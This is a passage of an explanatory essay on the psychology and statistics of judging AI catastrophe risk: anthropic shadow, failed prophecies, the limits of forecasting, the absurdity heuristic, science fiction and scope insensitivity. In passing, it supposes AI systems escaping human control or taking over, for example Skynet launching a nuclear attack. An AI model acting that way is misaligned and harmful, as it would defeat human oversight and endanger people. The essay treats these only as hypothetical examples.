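
Ćirković and colleagues give an example in which a giant eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and people have a 10% chance of surviving it. Among 1,000 inhabited planets, eruptions would strike 500 and leave survivors on 50. Together with the 500 planets without eruptions, 550 would still have inhabitants, and only 50 of those, or 1 in 11, would have had an eruption. The real chance was 1 in 2, or 5.5 times as high. The gap grows as eruptions become deadlier. For events that would certainly kill everyone,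 Ćirković and colleagues concluded that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their ceiling against this worry. They assumed that a species needs time to develop science, and that only species that survive that long can ask about their own past. In most versions of the model, this made little difference. If the step to science happens by chance at a constant rate, the strictest ceiling moves by a factor of about 1.2 at most. This is because in a very dangerous world, the few species that reached science would have done so unusually fast and would look back on a much shorter history than ours. The ceiling fails only if science cannot arise early, for example if it always takes almost exactly 200,000 years. They thought this implausible, partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools more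 than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas thinks no correction is necessary. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024), he imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would have survived to observe an eruption that wiped out everyone on Earth. Both study Earth's geological record and find the same eruptions, none of them fatal. Jill can treat the record as evidence about how often eruptions happen. Jack can do the same, even though he could not have found a fatal eruption, because what he should believe depends on the evidence he has, not on the evidence he might have had.

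The example of the 1,000 planets is misleading here because it shows what survivors would find if the chance were already known to be 1 in 2, whereas Jack is trying to work out the chance. Suppose he finds one eruption in 11 periods and compares a chance of 1 in 2 per period with a chance of 1 in 11. His own survival favours the lower figure by about 281 to 1, because a species facing the higher one would almost certainly have died out. After allowing for survival, the small number of eruptions favours the higher figure by about 3.9 to 1, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed. Combining the two leaves odds of about 72 to 1 for the lower figure, exactly what he would get for a coin that had landed heads once in 11 tosses. In Thomas's view, the argument for a shadow counts the second effect but leaves out the first.

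His reply depends on a premise about how to reason when the number of people who exist depends on the event in question. Philosophers dispute this premise, and he defends it but expects others to reject it. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post from 2022, had already argued against the anthropic shadow effect, though its author claimed to be extremely uncertain. *A Pin and a Balloon* accepts the effect and suggests that in most plausible cases it shortens Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave at least millions of years.

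Thomas's argument seems stronger, but the dispute hardly affects estimates for AI, because it is about how to read a long record and AI's record is short.

### Failed prophecies

People have a long record of predicting the end of the world, and PauseAI admits in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that every prediction so far has been wrong. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of powerful AI, so it has no reason to exaggerate this point. It adds that people who hear about AI catastrophe tend to group it with the predictions of doomsday cults, and asks its supporters to be patient with people who react this way.

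Treating these failures as a reference class is defensible. After 100 failed prophecies, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 in 102 chance of coming true. The record also shows that sincere conviction and a devoted following are poor evidence that the world is about to end. If Thomas is right, our survival is evidence that prophecies of extinction are usually false, so a believer can't dismiss their failures on the grounds that nobody would be left to count a success.

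A better objection is that someone who explains how an AI system might escape control makes claims that others can check, while a preacher who calculates a date from scripture gives us no mechanism to examine. The sceptic can answer that every prophet thought his own reasons were exceptional, and that if we narrow the class to warnings about AI, we will have no past cases to count.

Many warnings about AI give a probability rather than a date, so a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence against them. If 20 people each warned of a different danger with a 5% chance of happening, and all 20 were right about the odds, there would be a 36% chance that none of the dangers materialised. Failed prophecies are a good reason to start out sceptical and demand an argument, but we then have to judge that argument by whether its steps are sound.

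### Are the estimates fit for policy?

If there is no suitable record, forecasters can try to calculate the risk from theory. That works reasonably well for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones and use physics to estimate how much damage a given impact would do. Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue that AI has neither a reference class nor a theory of this kind. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point out that estimates from informed people differ by a factor of 100 or more.

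We normally judge forecasters by their track records, but Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why this fails for very unlikely events. One forecaster knows the true probability of everything. Another is equally good but never gives a figure below 1%, so she gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of one in a hundred. The first forecaster should score better, but only on events with a probability below 1%, and even there the difference is tiny. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate small risks enormously and keep an excellent reputation.

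Estimates of extinction risk may be too high more often than too low. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also gives unsure forecasters a reason to pick the high end of their range, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens.

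That last argument has a gap, because forecasters are penalized for underestimating a risk only after the event, and an extinction would leave no one to penalize them. A forecaster who puts a yearly risk at one in a million when it is really 1% has, by the same arithmetic as before, an 82% chance of looking right for 20 years. Track records therefore reveal underestimates of extinction risk almost as poorly as they reveal overestimates.

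Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave a more general reason to distrust very small estimates in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When an argument concludes that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the argument itself may contain a mistake. Let *A* mean that the argument is sound and *X* that the disaster happens. Then

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* given *A*) × *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X* given not *A*) × *P*(not *A*)

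Suppose a safety argument puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that one in a thousand such arguments is faulty, and that the risk would be one in a thousand if this argument were faulty. The possibility of a faulty argument then adds one in a million to the total risk, a thousand times the figure the argument gave. Anyone who claims that AI catastrophe has a negligible probability therefore needs an argument reliable enough to support such a small number.

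Narayanan and Kapoor quote a similar point from Bostrom and call it reasonable, but observe that no model can calculate the probability that the model itself is wrong, so whoever fills in the second half of the formula is guessing again. The formula can also lower a high estimate. If an argument for AI catastrophe implies a 50% risk, but has only a 20% chance of being sound and the risk would otherwise be 0.1%, the total risk is about 10%. The possibility of faulty arguments is therefore a reason to avoid both very high and very low estimates, but it does not make catastrophe likely.

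The practical disagreement is about what governments should do in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help across a wide range of possible risks, even if the true risk is negligible, and they oppose restrictions on AI development. They argue that because restrictions limit people's freedom, those who propose them must justify their risk estimates, while opponents don't carry the same burden. This principle is about the use of state power, so someone could accept everything they say about forecasting and still reject it. A reader raised a related objection in the comments on the essay, asking how, if the risk is so uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably make things worse.

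Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that assigning probabilities to such events is useful and can inform policy. She disclosed that she worked for Metaculus, a forecasting website. The strongest argument for this position is that governments cannot avoid acting on some estimate of the odds. Posner worked backwards from spending on asteroids to the probability that would justify it, and anyone could do the same for AI. A government that refuses to state a probability still spends a definite amount, and its refusal makes the assumption behind that spending harder to criticise.

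But stating a number doesn't guarantee that anyone will understand it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using the word "optimist".

More recent work has looked for alternatives to giving either a single probability or none. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, an issue brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) agrees that there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risk from AI and that expert judgement may be the best evidence available. He argues that policymakers can still ask experts for more than a probability, and recommends other tools for expressing uncertainty. This is a good recommendation because an expert who says "5%" might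 have strong grounds for that figure or might have picked it without evidence to rule out 0.01% or 50%, and a government would have reason to treat the two answers differently. In the second case, it might learn more by funding research than by asking another hundred experts.

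## The absurdity heuristic: dismissing what sounds strange

The absurdity heuristic means treating a claim as improbable because it sounds strange. People can do this even when they have no past record or theory from which to estimate a probability. Posner blamed this reaction for the neglect of some catastrophes, and Yudkowsky named it in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, a 2007 post on LessWrong. An event seems less likely the less it resembles what normally happens. Yudkowsky's examples were an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, dead people coming back to life and machines thinking, the last of which sounds much less strange now than it did in 2007.

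The reaction is usually right, since most objects do fall and scrambled eggs stay scrambled. Yudkowsky called it absurdity bias only where something better should have overridden it. For example, a person who can calculate that a helium balloon will rise should trust the calculation over the feeling that things fall. Statistics can also be more trustworthy than a surface impression. Yudkowsky thought studies had found no net benefit from extra spending on medicine, and that people rejected this only because everyone knows medicine cures. Finally, a familiar pattern may not last through the period a prediction covers, and Yudkowsky thought that over fifty years it usually doesn't. In 1913 prosecutors accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud, partly for saying that radio would soon carry the human voice across the Atlantic, which engineers achieved in 1915.

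The balloon is a poor comparison because the case for AI catastrophe is an argument, not a calculation. The point about fifty-year changes fits better, but it only removes one reason for rejecting the claim. If strangeness is a bad guide to the distant future, we need some other way to tell whether a strange prediction is true.

Yudkowsky also suspected that people react more strongly when a strange claim comes with a plan or a request. Someone who says he saw a little blue man yesterday sounds odd, but he sounds like a cheat if he adds that the little blue man will bring a pot of gold in exchange for your wallet. Warnings about AI often come with a request for money or new laws, so they may provoke the stronger reaction. This suspicion is partly reasonable, because a person who wants something has a motive to exaggerate.

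### Worse than answering 50%?

Yudkowsky also made the bolder claim that, over the last few centuries, the absurdity heuristic has done "worse than maximum entropy" at predicting the future. Entropy here measures uncertainty, and on a yes-or-no question it is highest when someone gives each answer a 50% probability. He was claiming that people would have predicted better by admitting they had no idea.

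Commenters on the post objected that he relied on a selected sample. People remember things that sounded absurd and then happened, such as flight, but few keep a list of absurd predictions that failed. *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how children judge what can happen, gives examples of people wrongly dismissing ideas and of people wrongly believing in them. Confident people argued that aircraft and nuclear energy would never work, but skeptics were right about the alchemists who spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold and the inventors who kept designing perpetual motion machines.

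We can make the disagreement precise with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm (to base 2) of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and an answer of 50% always scores −1 bit. Suppose a fraction *f* of the events that people dismiss as absurd go on to happen, and people give each one a probability of *p*. Their average score is

*average* = *f* × log₂ *p* + (1 − *f*) × log₂(1 − *p*)

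The table assumes that *f* is 10%, so that one dismissed event in ten happens.

| Probability given | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 10% | −3.32 | −0.15 | −0.47 |
| 1% | −6.64 | −0.01 | −0.68 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −9.97 | −0.001 | −1.00 |
| 1 in a million | −19.93 | Almost 0 | −1.99 |

People who give these events a 1% chance are wrong by a factor of ten, but they still do better than someone who always answers 50%. They would do worse only if they gave a probability below about 1 in 1,000. With a 1% estimate, they would do worse only if more than about 15% of the dismissed events happened.

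One commenter used the same figures, 1% and 10%, to defend Yudkowsky, arguing that each miss loses far more than the hits gain. That is correct if the alternative is the accurate figure of 10%, but the alternative in the claim was 50%.

Yudkowsky's claim does hold for people who treat "absurd" as "impossible", because assigning zero probability to something that then happens incurs an infinite penalty. He may have had them in mind, since he complained that people had refused even to consider what actually happened. But the remedy is to avoid extreme probabilities, not to ignore strangeness altogether. Another commenter similarly argued that a claim's strangeness can be some evidence against it without justifying a probability of one in a thousand.

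A person also cannot consistently assign a 50% probability to every strange claim. For example, at most one of the predictions that AI will kill everyone in 2040, in 2041 and in 2042 can come true, but at 50% each, their probabilities would add up to 150%.

To check whether one in ten is realistic, somebody would have to collect old predictions, establish which sounded absurd at the time, and count how many came true. Neither Yudkowsky nor the commenters gave such a count. One commenter recalled a list of predictions from 1900 of which perhaps half had turned out right or nearly right, but a list like that probably contains many predictions that nobody found absurd.

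### Where an argument can stop

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a widely read blog, thinks some reliance on absurdity is unavoidable. After he made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, a reader asked whether he was just using the absurdity heuristic. He conceded in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* that he was, but said a more careful argument would have used it as well.

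Suppose he had calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget. He would have been assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than anyone else. He could check that against the cost of earlier Saudi projects, but he would then be assuming that they had no secret, revolutionary building technique. He might find evidence against such a technique too, but that evidence would rest on further assumptions. Eventually he would have to reject some alternative because it sounds ridiculous.

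Alexander thinks a writer arguing in public can stop at the first point that readers accept. Nobody he knew of thought Neom was a good idea, so mockery was enough. Mockery is not enough when people disagree. As a young man, he read a book that claimed to prove extrasensory perception, looked for rebuttals, and found only sceptics calling it absurd. He learned nothing from them. People who laugh at AI catastrophe in front of a divided audience are just as uninformative.

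People thinking alone have no audience to tell them where to stop, and Alexander admits that he has only partial remedies for this. One is to write down predictions and check them. If a third of the things that someone calls 1% likely happen, she is dismissing ideas too soon. By the formula above, she would score about −2.2 bits, far worse than if she had answered 50% every time. But a good score on elections and football results is little evidence of good judgement about AI catastrophe.

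Alexander also suggests asking why a claim has come up. If someone guesses for no reason that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, we can dismiss the guess. But the Saudi government had backed Neom, so Alexander had to explain why it would waste $500 billion on an absurd idea. His explanation was that people were afraid to contradict a megalomaniac ruler. By this test, AI catastrophe deserves consideration because some of the people who build AI systems take it seriously, and a sceptic has to explain why. Alexander dislikes that this approach encourages people to speculate about their opponents' motives instead of answering their arguments.

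One commenter on Yudkowsky's post offered a more sympathetic explanation of why people stop early. A sense of absurdity feels direct and reliable, whereas a long abstract argument could go wrong at many points. People who know they are bad at abstract reasoning have particular reason to distrust it. The argument for AI catastrophe has several steps, so some of this caution is sensible.

### Resemblance

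There appears to be no experimental literature on the absurdity heuristic under that name, so the evidence has to come from related research. Yudkowsky described it as the mirror image of the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Kahneman and Tversky (1972) wrote in *On the Psychology of Prediction, No. 4* that people who predict this way pay little or no attention to how common each outcome is.

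Their best-known demonstration used a short description of Tom W., a tidy and rather mechanical graduate student with little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them, and a third estimated what share of all graduate students each field had. The likelihood rankings correlated 0.97 with the resemblance rankings and −0.65 with the estimated shares. People thought Tom probably studied something like computer science, although they knew it was a small field.

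Representativeness has held up fairly well. In a preregistered experiment with 623 online participants, researchers reproduced the results of eight of nine problems from a different Kahneman and Tversky paper from 1972. The Tom W. result is less settled. Chan and Feldman proposed repeating the studies in the paper that reported it, with 800 participants. Rahal (2024), in *The Representativeness Heuristic Revisited*, approved the plan before they collected any data, so it is not evidence that the result recurs. One reviewer of the plan referred to inconsistent results in earlier attempts.

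The absurdity heuristic could raise or lower the perceived risk from AI, depending on what people compare AI with. People who think of AI as ordinary software should find an AI takeover very unlikely, because it doesn't resemble anything that spreadsheets or search engines have done, but people who think of AI as a cleverer rival species may find a takeover quite plausible.

### Ease of imagining

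A strange event can also be hard to picture. Tversky and Kahneman had suggested that people judge unfamiliar events by how easily they can imagine them, and later experimenters tested this by telling people what to imagine. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) studied 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. He had some imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others imagine Gerald Ford winning. Students were more likely to predict a win for the candidate they had imagined winning.

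Carroll's students could easily picture a president, but for AI it matters more what happens when people struggle to imagine something. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985). They told students about a fictitious illness, giving some a version with symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others a version with vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver. Some students only read the description, while others also tried to imagine having the illness. Imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch it, but those who tried to imagine the vague symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it than those who had only read about them.

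This is probably the closest experimental parallel to dismissing a danger because it is hard to imagine. A later experiment with undergraduates reported the same pattern for a fictitious disease. But the illness was a personal risk to the students and strange only in its symptoms. The explanation also relies on the feeling of ease or difficulty, as does the explanation for the assertiveness experiment, which failed to replicate in two large studies.

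If the result does carry over, a vague warning could be worse than none. A person who tries to imagine "loss of control to a misaligned system" and fails might end up less worried than before. A detailed story would be easier to imagine and therefore more persuasive, but adding details can only make it less probable.

### Confusing the improbable with the impossible

Research with children separates strangeness from low probability more clearly. Shtulman and Carey (2007), in *Improbable or impossible?*, asked 48 children aged four to eight and 16 adults whether various events could happen in real life. Everyone agreed that a person could eat an apple and that nobody could turn applesauce back into an apple. Adults also accepted events that are possible but odd, such as drinking onion juice or finding an alligator under the bed. Most children under seven said these couldn't happen, and even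 the eight-year-olds accepted far fewer of them than the adults did.

According to Goulding and colleagues, researchers have replicated this result many times, with different events and methods and with children in China and Iran. The children do accept some unlikely events. For example, they understand that a person could draw the only red marble from a bag that also holds ten blue ones. They probably also distinguish the strange from the impossible to some degree, since Stahl and Feigenson (2024), in *Young children distinguish the impossible from the merely improbable*, found signs of this in how 335 two- and three-year-olds learned from surprising events.

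In *Children affirm the possibility of improbable events*, Goulding and Friedman told 120 children aged four to six either an ordinary fact or an improbable one, then asked about a related improbable event. Children were more willing to accept that the event was possible if they knew of something similar. In related work, children who had heard about a pet elephant were more likely to believe in a pet zebra.

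Explanations were less effective. When researchers told children how a juicer works, using apples as the example, the children were no more willing to believe in cauliflower juice. The same explanation did help when the example was pickle juice. In another study, six- and seven-year-olds could describe how someone might get a peacock, perhaps from a pet shop, but still insisted that nobody could own one.

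Adults seem to use precedents too. Their judgements of whether an event is possible closely follow their judgements of whether anything similar has happened. Most people agree that someone could live to 120 but not to 200, and few could give a biological reason. They know of people who have lived a little past 100, so 120 seems close enough and 200 doesn't.

If adults treat AI in the same way, a step-by-step explanation of how a system could escape human control may persuade almost nobody, while an example of a system that had partly done so could persuade many. But there is little sign that adults share the children's reaction and merely suppress it. Under time pressure, adults become more likely to call immoral acts impossible, but no more likely to call improbable events impossible. The parallel is also limited because the experimenters asked whether events could ever happen, while many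 people who disagree about AI catastrophe accept that it could happen and disagree about whether the chance is nearer to 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

### Science fiction

Far more people have seen films in which machines try to exterminate humanity than films in which a particle accelerator destroys the Earth. By the reasoning that Tversky and Kahneman applied to films about nuclear war, the films about machines should make AI catastrophe seem more likely. But they could also have the opposite effect, because someone who hears a warning about AI and thinks of *The Terminator* may dismiss the warning as fiction. The same person could find the event easy to picture and still think it too silly to raise with colleagues.

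In 2007 Yudkowsky coined the term "generalization from fictional evidence" for the mistake of treating a story as a past case. Screenwriters choose events because they are exciting, not because they are likely. They need an enemy that the audience can see and heroes who have some chance of winning, so film robots carry guns and lose in the end. A viewer who expects a real AI system to behave like this is wrongly treating the screenwriter's choices as evidence about AI, and so is a viewer who decides that AI is safe because the film was ridiculous.

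Agar and Vilaça argue in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (2025) that fiction makes people worry too much. Their main example is Skynet, the system in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and launches a nuclear attack. They call it charismatic, borrowing the sociologist Max Weber's word for leaders who seem to have superhuman powers. They also borrow the idea of a "finite pool of worry" from the psychologist Elke Weber, who argued that people can attend to only so many problems. On this view, worrying about Skynet leaves people with less concern for climate change, which has no comparable villain.

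Agar and Vilaça distinguish intrinsic causes of worry, which bring new evidence about a danger, from extrinsic causes, which don't. ChatGPT's abilities gave people an intrinsic reason to worry somewhat more about AI, whereas a new *Terminator* film would be a purely extrinsic cause. Agar and Vilaça conjecture that some of the recent rise in concern is extrinsic, but offer no data on how much.

They also decline to estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, so they have no standard for "too much". Fischhoff's objection to Posner applies here too, although this time the claim is that people overrate a danger. They note that a language model is very unlikely to have found America's nuclear launch codes in its training data. That is a good reason to doubt the plot of *Terminator 2*, but an AI system could cause a catastrophe in other ways.

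Surveys can't easily show whether films raise or lower concern about AI, because people who already worry about AI may be more inclined to watch films about it. A better test would randomly assign people to watch a film about hostile machines or one about something else, then ask them how likely an AI catastrophe is and whether a politician who warned of one would sound foolish. If the film about hostile machines raised both the estimated likelihood and the share of people who said the politician would sound foolish, it would have made the danger easier to imagine but also harder to mention without ridicule.

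Agar and Vilaça accept that an extrinsic cause can sometimes improve people's judgement. They write that if the world worries too little about climate change, a well-made film with attractive actors could bring concern closer to what the danger warrants without adding any evidence. Similarly, if people dismiss AI catastrophe only because it sounds strange, a silly film about Skynet that frightens them could make their level of concern more accurate, though for a bad reason.

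## Scope insensitivity: weak response to larger numbers

Someone who accepts that AI could kill everyone still has to decide how much effort prevention deserves. Scope insensitivity, which Yudkowsky's list calls scope neglect, means valuing the prevention of a harm with little regard to how many it affects. People who judge this way might be barely more concerned about eight billion deaths than about eight million.

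### The oil ponds

The best-known evidence comes from research for a legal dispute. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska, and Exxon expected claims for damage to wildlife that most Americans would never see. This wildlife has no market price, so economists estimate its worth by asking people what they would pay to protect it, a method called contingent valuation. The Congressional Research Service reviewed the method in *Natural Resources*. It warned that ignoring these values could seriously understate losses, but expected the surveys to become more controversial.

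Exxon hired economists to test contingent valuation. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues questioned about 1,200 shoppers at two Atlanta-area malls. The shoppers read that migrating waterfowl were dying in ponds of waste oil, and that the owners could prevent this by covering the ponds with wire nets, which would raise prices for consumers. Each shopper read one of three figures for the number of birds that died each year (2,000, 20,000 or 200,000), then wrote down the most their household would agree to pay annually to save them.

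The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. The result surprised Desvousges, who had expected the survey to pass such a simple test. Individual answers varied widely, so these averages have a large margin of error. Going by the published spreads, the true average could have risen by as much as $37 between 2,000 and 200,000 birds, or fallen slightly. Even a $37 rise would be an increase of less than 50% for a hundred times as many birds.

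The questionnaire may have caused some of this. It also gave the deaths as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on the migration route: "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent". A shopper who went by the percentages would have seen a small fraction in every version. When the team tested early drafts, many people estimated the programme's cost instead of what the birds were worth to them. The team added wording to prevent this, but anyone who still estimated the cost had good reason to ignore the number of birds, because a net costs the same however many birds it saves.

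Exxon also had an interest in the result. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists, writes in a foreword to the 2010 edition that the team chose its topics without pressure or guidance from the company. Desvousges recalls in his preface that the team was responding to a list of research ideas from Exxon.

### Three explanations

Kahneman and two colleagues proposed that people judge a problem's value by a typical image of it. People asked what they would pay to save birds from oil would picture one exhausted bird soaked in it, and their feelings about that bird would determine their offer. Because the number of birds barely changes the image, it would have little effect on the offer.

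In an earlier paper with Jack Knetsch, Kahneman had suggested that people are buying moral satisfaction, paying enough to feel good about themselves, and that this amount depends on the person rather than the number of birds. The economist Glenn Harrison suggested that households have a fixed budget for good causes, so they answer any question about the environment with the amount they are willing to spend on the environment as a whole.

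All three explanations predict roughly equal offers in the oil-pond study, so other experiments are needed to distinguish them. If people have a fixed budget, those who have just agreed to pay for clean lakes should offer less for birds. If they are valuing an image, they should offer more for an appealing animal than for an ugly one, even when the number of animals is the same.

Which explanation is right matters for AI because they suggest different remedies. Describing the victims more vividly might help if people are responding to an image, but it would not if they have a fixed budget.

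### A formula for weak responses

A simple formula makes it possible to compare studies that asked about different things. Let *N* be the number affected, and suppose that

*value* = *N*^*b*

If *b* is 1, doubling the number doubles the value. If *b* is 0, the number makes no difference. We can estimate *b* from two versions of the same question:

*b* = log(ratio of the offers) ÷ log(ratio of the numbers)

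Richard Carson and Robert Mitchell, two specialists in these surveys, asked people what they would pay to reduce the risk of death from chlorinated drinking water. When the stated risk rose by a factor of 607.5, the average offer rose from $3.78 to $15.23. This gives

*b* = log(15.23 ÷ 3.78) ÷ log(607.5) ≈ 0.217

At that rate, 100 times as many deaths would raise the response by a factor of only 100^0.217, or about 2.7.

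The table also includes the oil ponds and a survey in four western US states, in which people said they would pay 28% more to protect all 57 wilderness areas than to protect one.

| What people would pay for | Increase in number or risk | Increase in average offer | *b* | Response to 100 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving birds from oil ponds | 100 times | 1.10 times | 0.02 | 1.1 times |
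| Protecting wilderness areas | 57 times | 1.28 times | 0.06 | 1.3 times |
| Safer drinking water | About 600 times | 4.03 times | 0.22 | 2.7 times |

Even with the highest of these values, eight billion deaths would weigh only about 140 times as much as one death. This figure is an illustration rather than a prediction, because two points cannot determine the shape of a curve. A rule that adds $4.11 for every tenfold increase in risk fits the water data equally well. If the risk rose by another factor of 607.5, people would offer about $61 under the formula but about $27 under the rule. No survey has asked people to pay to save enough lives to show which is right at the scale of extinction.

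### Do better surveys find a stronger response?

Carson disputed that people are insensitive to scope. He had worked for the other side in the *Exxon Valdez* dispute, on the damage survey that Alaska commissioned. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) later described that survey. In a 1997 review, he argued that in most studies comparing separate groups, people had offered to pay more for larger benefits. He blamed many of the exceptions on poor design, such as vague descriptions and questionnaires that shoppers filled in by themselves, as in the oil-pond study.

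By then, passing this test had become a condition for using such surveys. In 1993, an expert panel convened by a US government agency had recommended that researchers using them show that offers rise with the size of the harm. Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train objected in 2012 that a statistically significant increase isn't necessarily an adequate one. In the water study, for example, offers clearly rose with the risk, but only by a factor of 4 when the risk rose by a factor of 600.

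Carson's reply refutes the claim, often made in popular accounts of the oil pond study, that people ignore numbers altogether, but it doesn't refute the claim that they respond weakly to larger numbers.

Boyle wrote in 2010 that detecting sensitivity to scope was still difficult. He thought the usual test was unfairly hard because each person sees only one size of harm, whereas shoppers can compare products side by side. Economists have increasingly turned to surveys that show people several options at once, and one comparison found more sensitivity to scope with this method. But the method may exaggerate what people would actually pay.

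### Numbing and the single victim

The oil-pond study was about birds, and people might respond differently to human lives. Dickert et al. (2015), in *Scope insensitivity*, describe two ways concern could fail to keep up with the number of human deaths. In psychophysical numbing, each additional life counts for less than the one before, much as in the formula. In compassion collapse, sympathy falls as the number of victims grows. The formula can't describe a collapse unless *b* is negative, because otherwise *N*^*b* never falls as *N* rises.

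Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) tested numbing in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*. Their first two studies kept the number of lives saved the same and changed the number at risk, and people thought an intervention did more good when fewer lives were at risk. In a third study, people said a medical treatment would have to save many more lives to deserve a fixed amount of funding when the disease threatened more people.

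Attempts to repeat these findings have had mixed results overall, according to FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*. In *Numbing or sensitization?*, Ziano, Xiao and colleagues tried to repeat the first two studies, asking whether it is better to save 4,500 lives out of 11,000 or out of 250,000. FORRT reports that three replications of the first study failed and produced the opposite effect, which the researchers called sensitization.

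Even if numbing is real, it does not necessarily make people neglect extinction. Anyone who judges by proportions should favor a policy that prevented extinction, because it would save 100% of those at risk. The same person would be much less impressed by a policy that cut the risk of extinction from 5% to 4.9%, though it would save eight million lives on average.

A related claim is that people give more to one identified victim than to many anonymous ones. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tried to correct this by telling people about the discrepancy. People then gave less to identified victims but no more to anonymous ones, so total giving fell.

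Maier and colleagues repeated this research and found no sign of the identifiable-victim effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* gives an estimate of zero, and even at the upper end of its margin of error the effect explains only 0.3% of the variation in people's responses. An earlier meta-analysis of 41 studies had found a correlation of only 0.05. According to UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, the effect did not appear in field experiments either.

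Maier and colleagues also re-analysed older studies with a statistical method that can pull estimates of real effects towards zero, according to Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*. But their own experiment's result doesn't depend on that method, so the claim that people neglect AI catastrophe because it has no single identifiable victim has little support.

### When is a weak response a mistake?

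If a family would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds, a proportional offer for 200,000 would be $8,000, which few families could afford. Desvousges and colleagues discarded any offer above a quarter of the respondent's income, so they would have excluded many proportional answers. But a limited budget doesn't explain why people offered as much as $80 for 2,000 birds, since they could have offered 80 cents for 2,000 and $80 for 200,000.

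It can also be reasonable to value each additional life less. A species of several million can lose 2,000 members without any lasting effect, and someone who cares more about the species than about individual birds may see little difference between the versions. This defence is weaker for human lives. *Sympathy and callousness* notes that a utilitarian, who wants to do the most good overall, should value lives equally, and many non-utilitarians would agree that the thousandth victim matters as much as the first.

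A weak response to human deaths also implies that deaths matter less when they have a single cause, which is hard to justify. Suppose one disaster kills 100 million people, while 100 separate disasters kill a million people each. With *b* at 0.217, the large disaster counts 2.7 times as much as one small disaster, while the small disasters together count 100 times as much as one. The separate disasters therefore count about 37 times as much as the large one, although the total death toll is the same.

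Each shopper in the oil-pond study saw only one number, so none of them contradicted themselves. Most people have no idea whether 2,000 is a lot of dead birds. The shoppers' answers may show that a number is hard to judge on its own, and they might have agreed to pay more for the larger numbers if they had seen all three versions.

### Is extinction uniquely bad?

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only extinction would end humanity's future. He expected most people to disagree.

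Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this prediction with an unspecified catastrophe. They lowered the smaller death toll to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst then said which difference was greater. The table shows how many of them found extinction uniquely bad, meaning they thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%.

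| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23% | 19% |
| The victims are zebras | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors go on to a very long and extremely good future | 77% | 67% |

Most people responded as Parfit had predicted. Every change increased the share who found extinction uniquely bad, though the increase for sterility in the American sample was not statistically significant. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate victims and tend to overlook the long-term future unless prompted to consider it.

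Someone who counts every living person equally would also give the majority answer, even though it looks like scope insensitivity, because the first step kills 80% of the population and the second kills only the remaining 20%. In the formula, the second step is greater only if *b* is above 3.1, which means giving later deaths far more weight than earlier ones. A self-interested participant would also choose the first step, since it raises their own chance of dying from zero to 80%, and the second adds only 20 percentage points.

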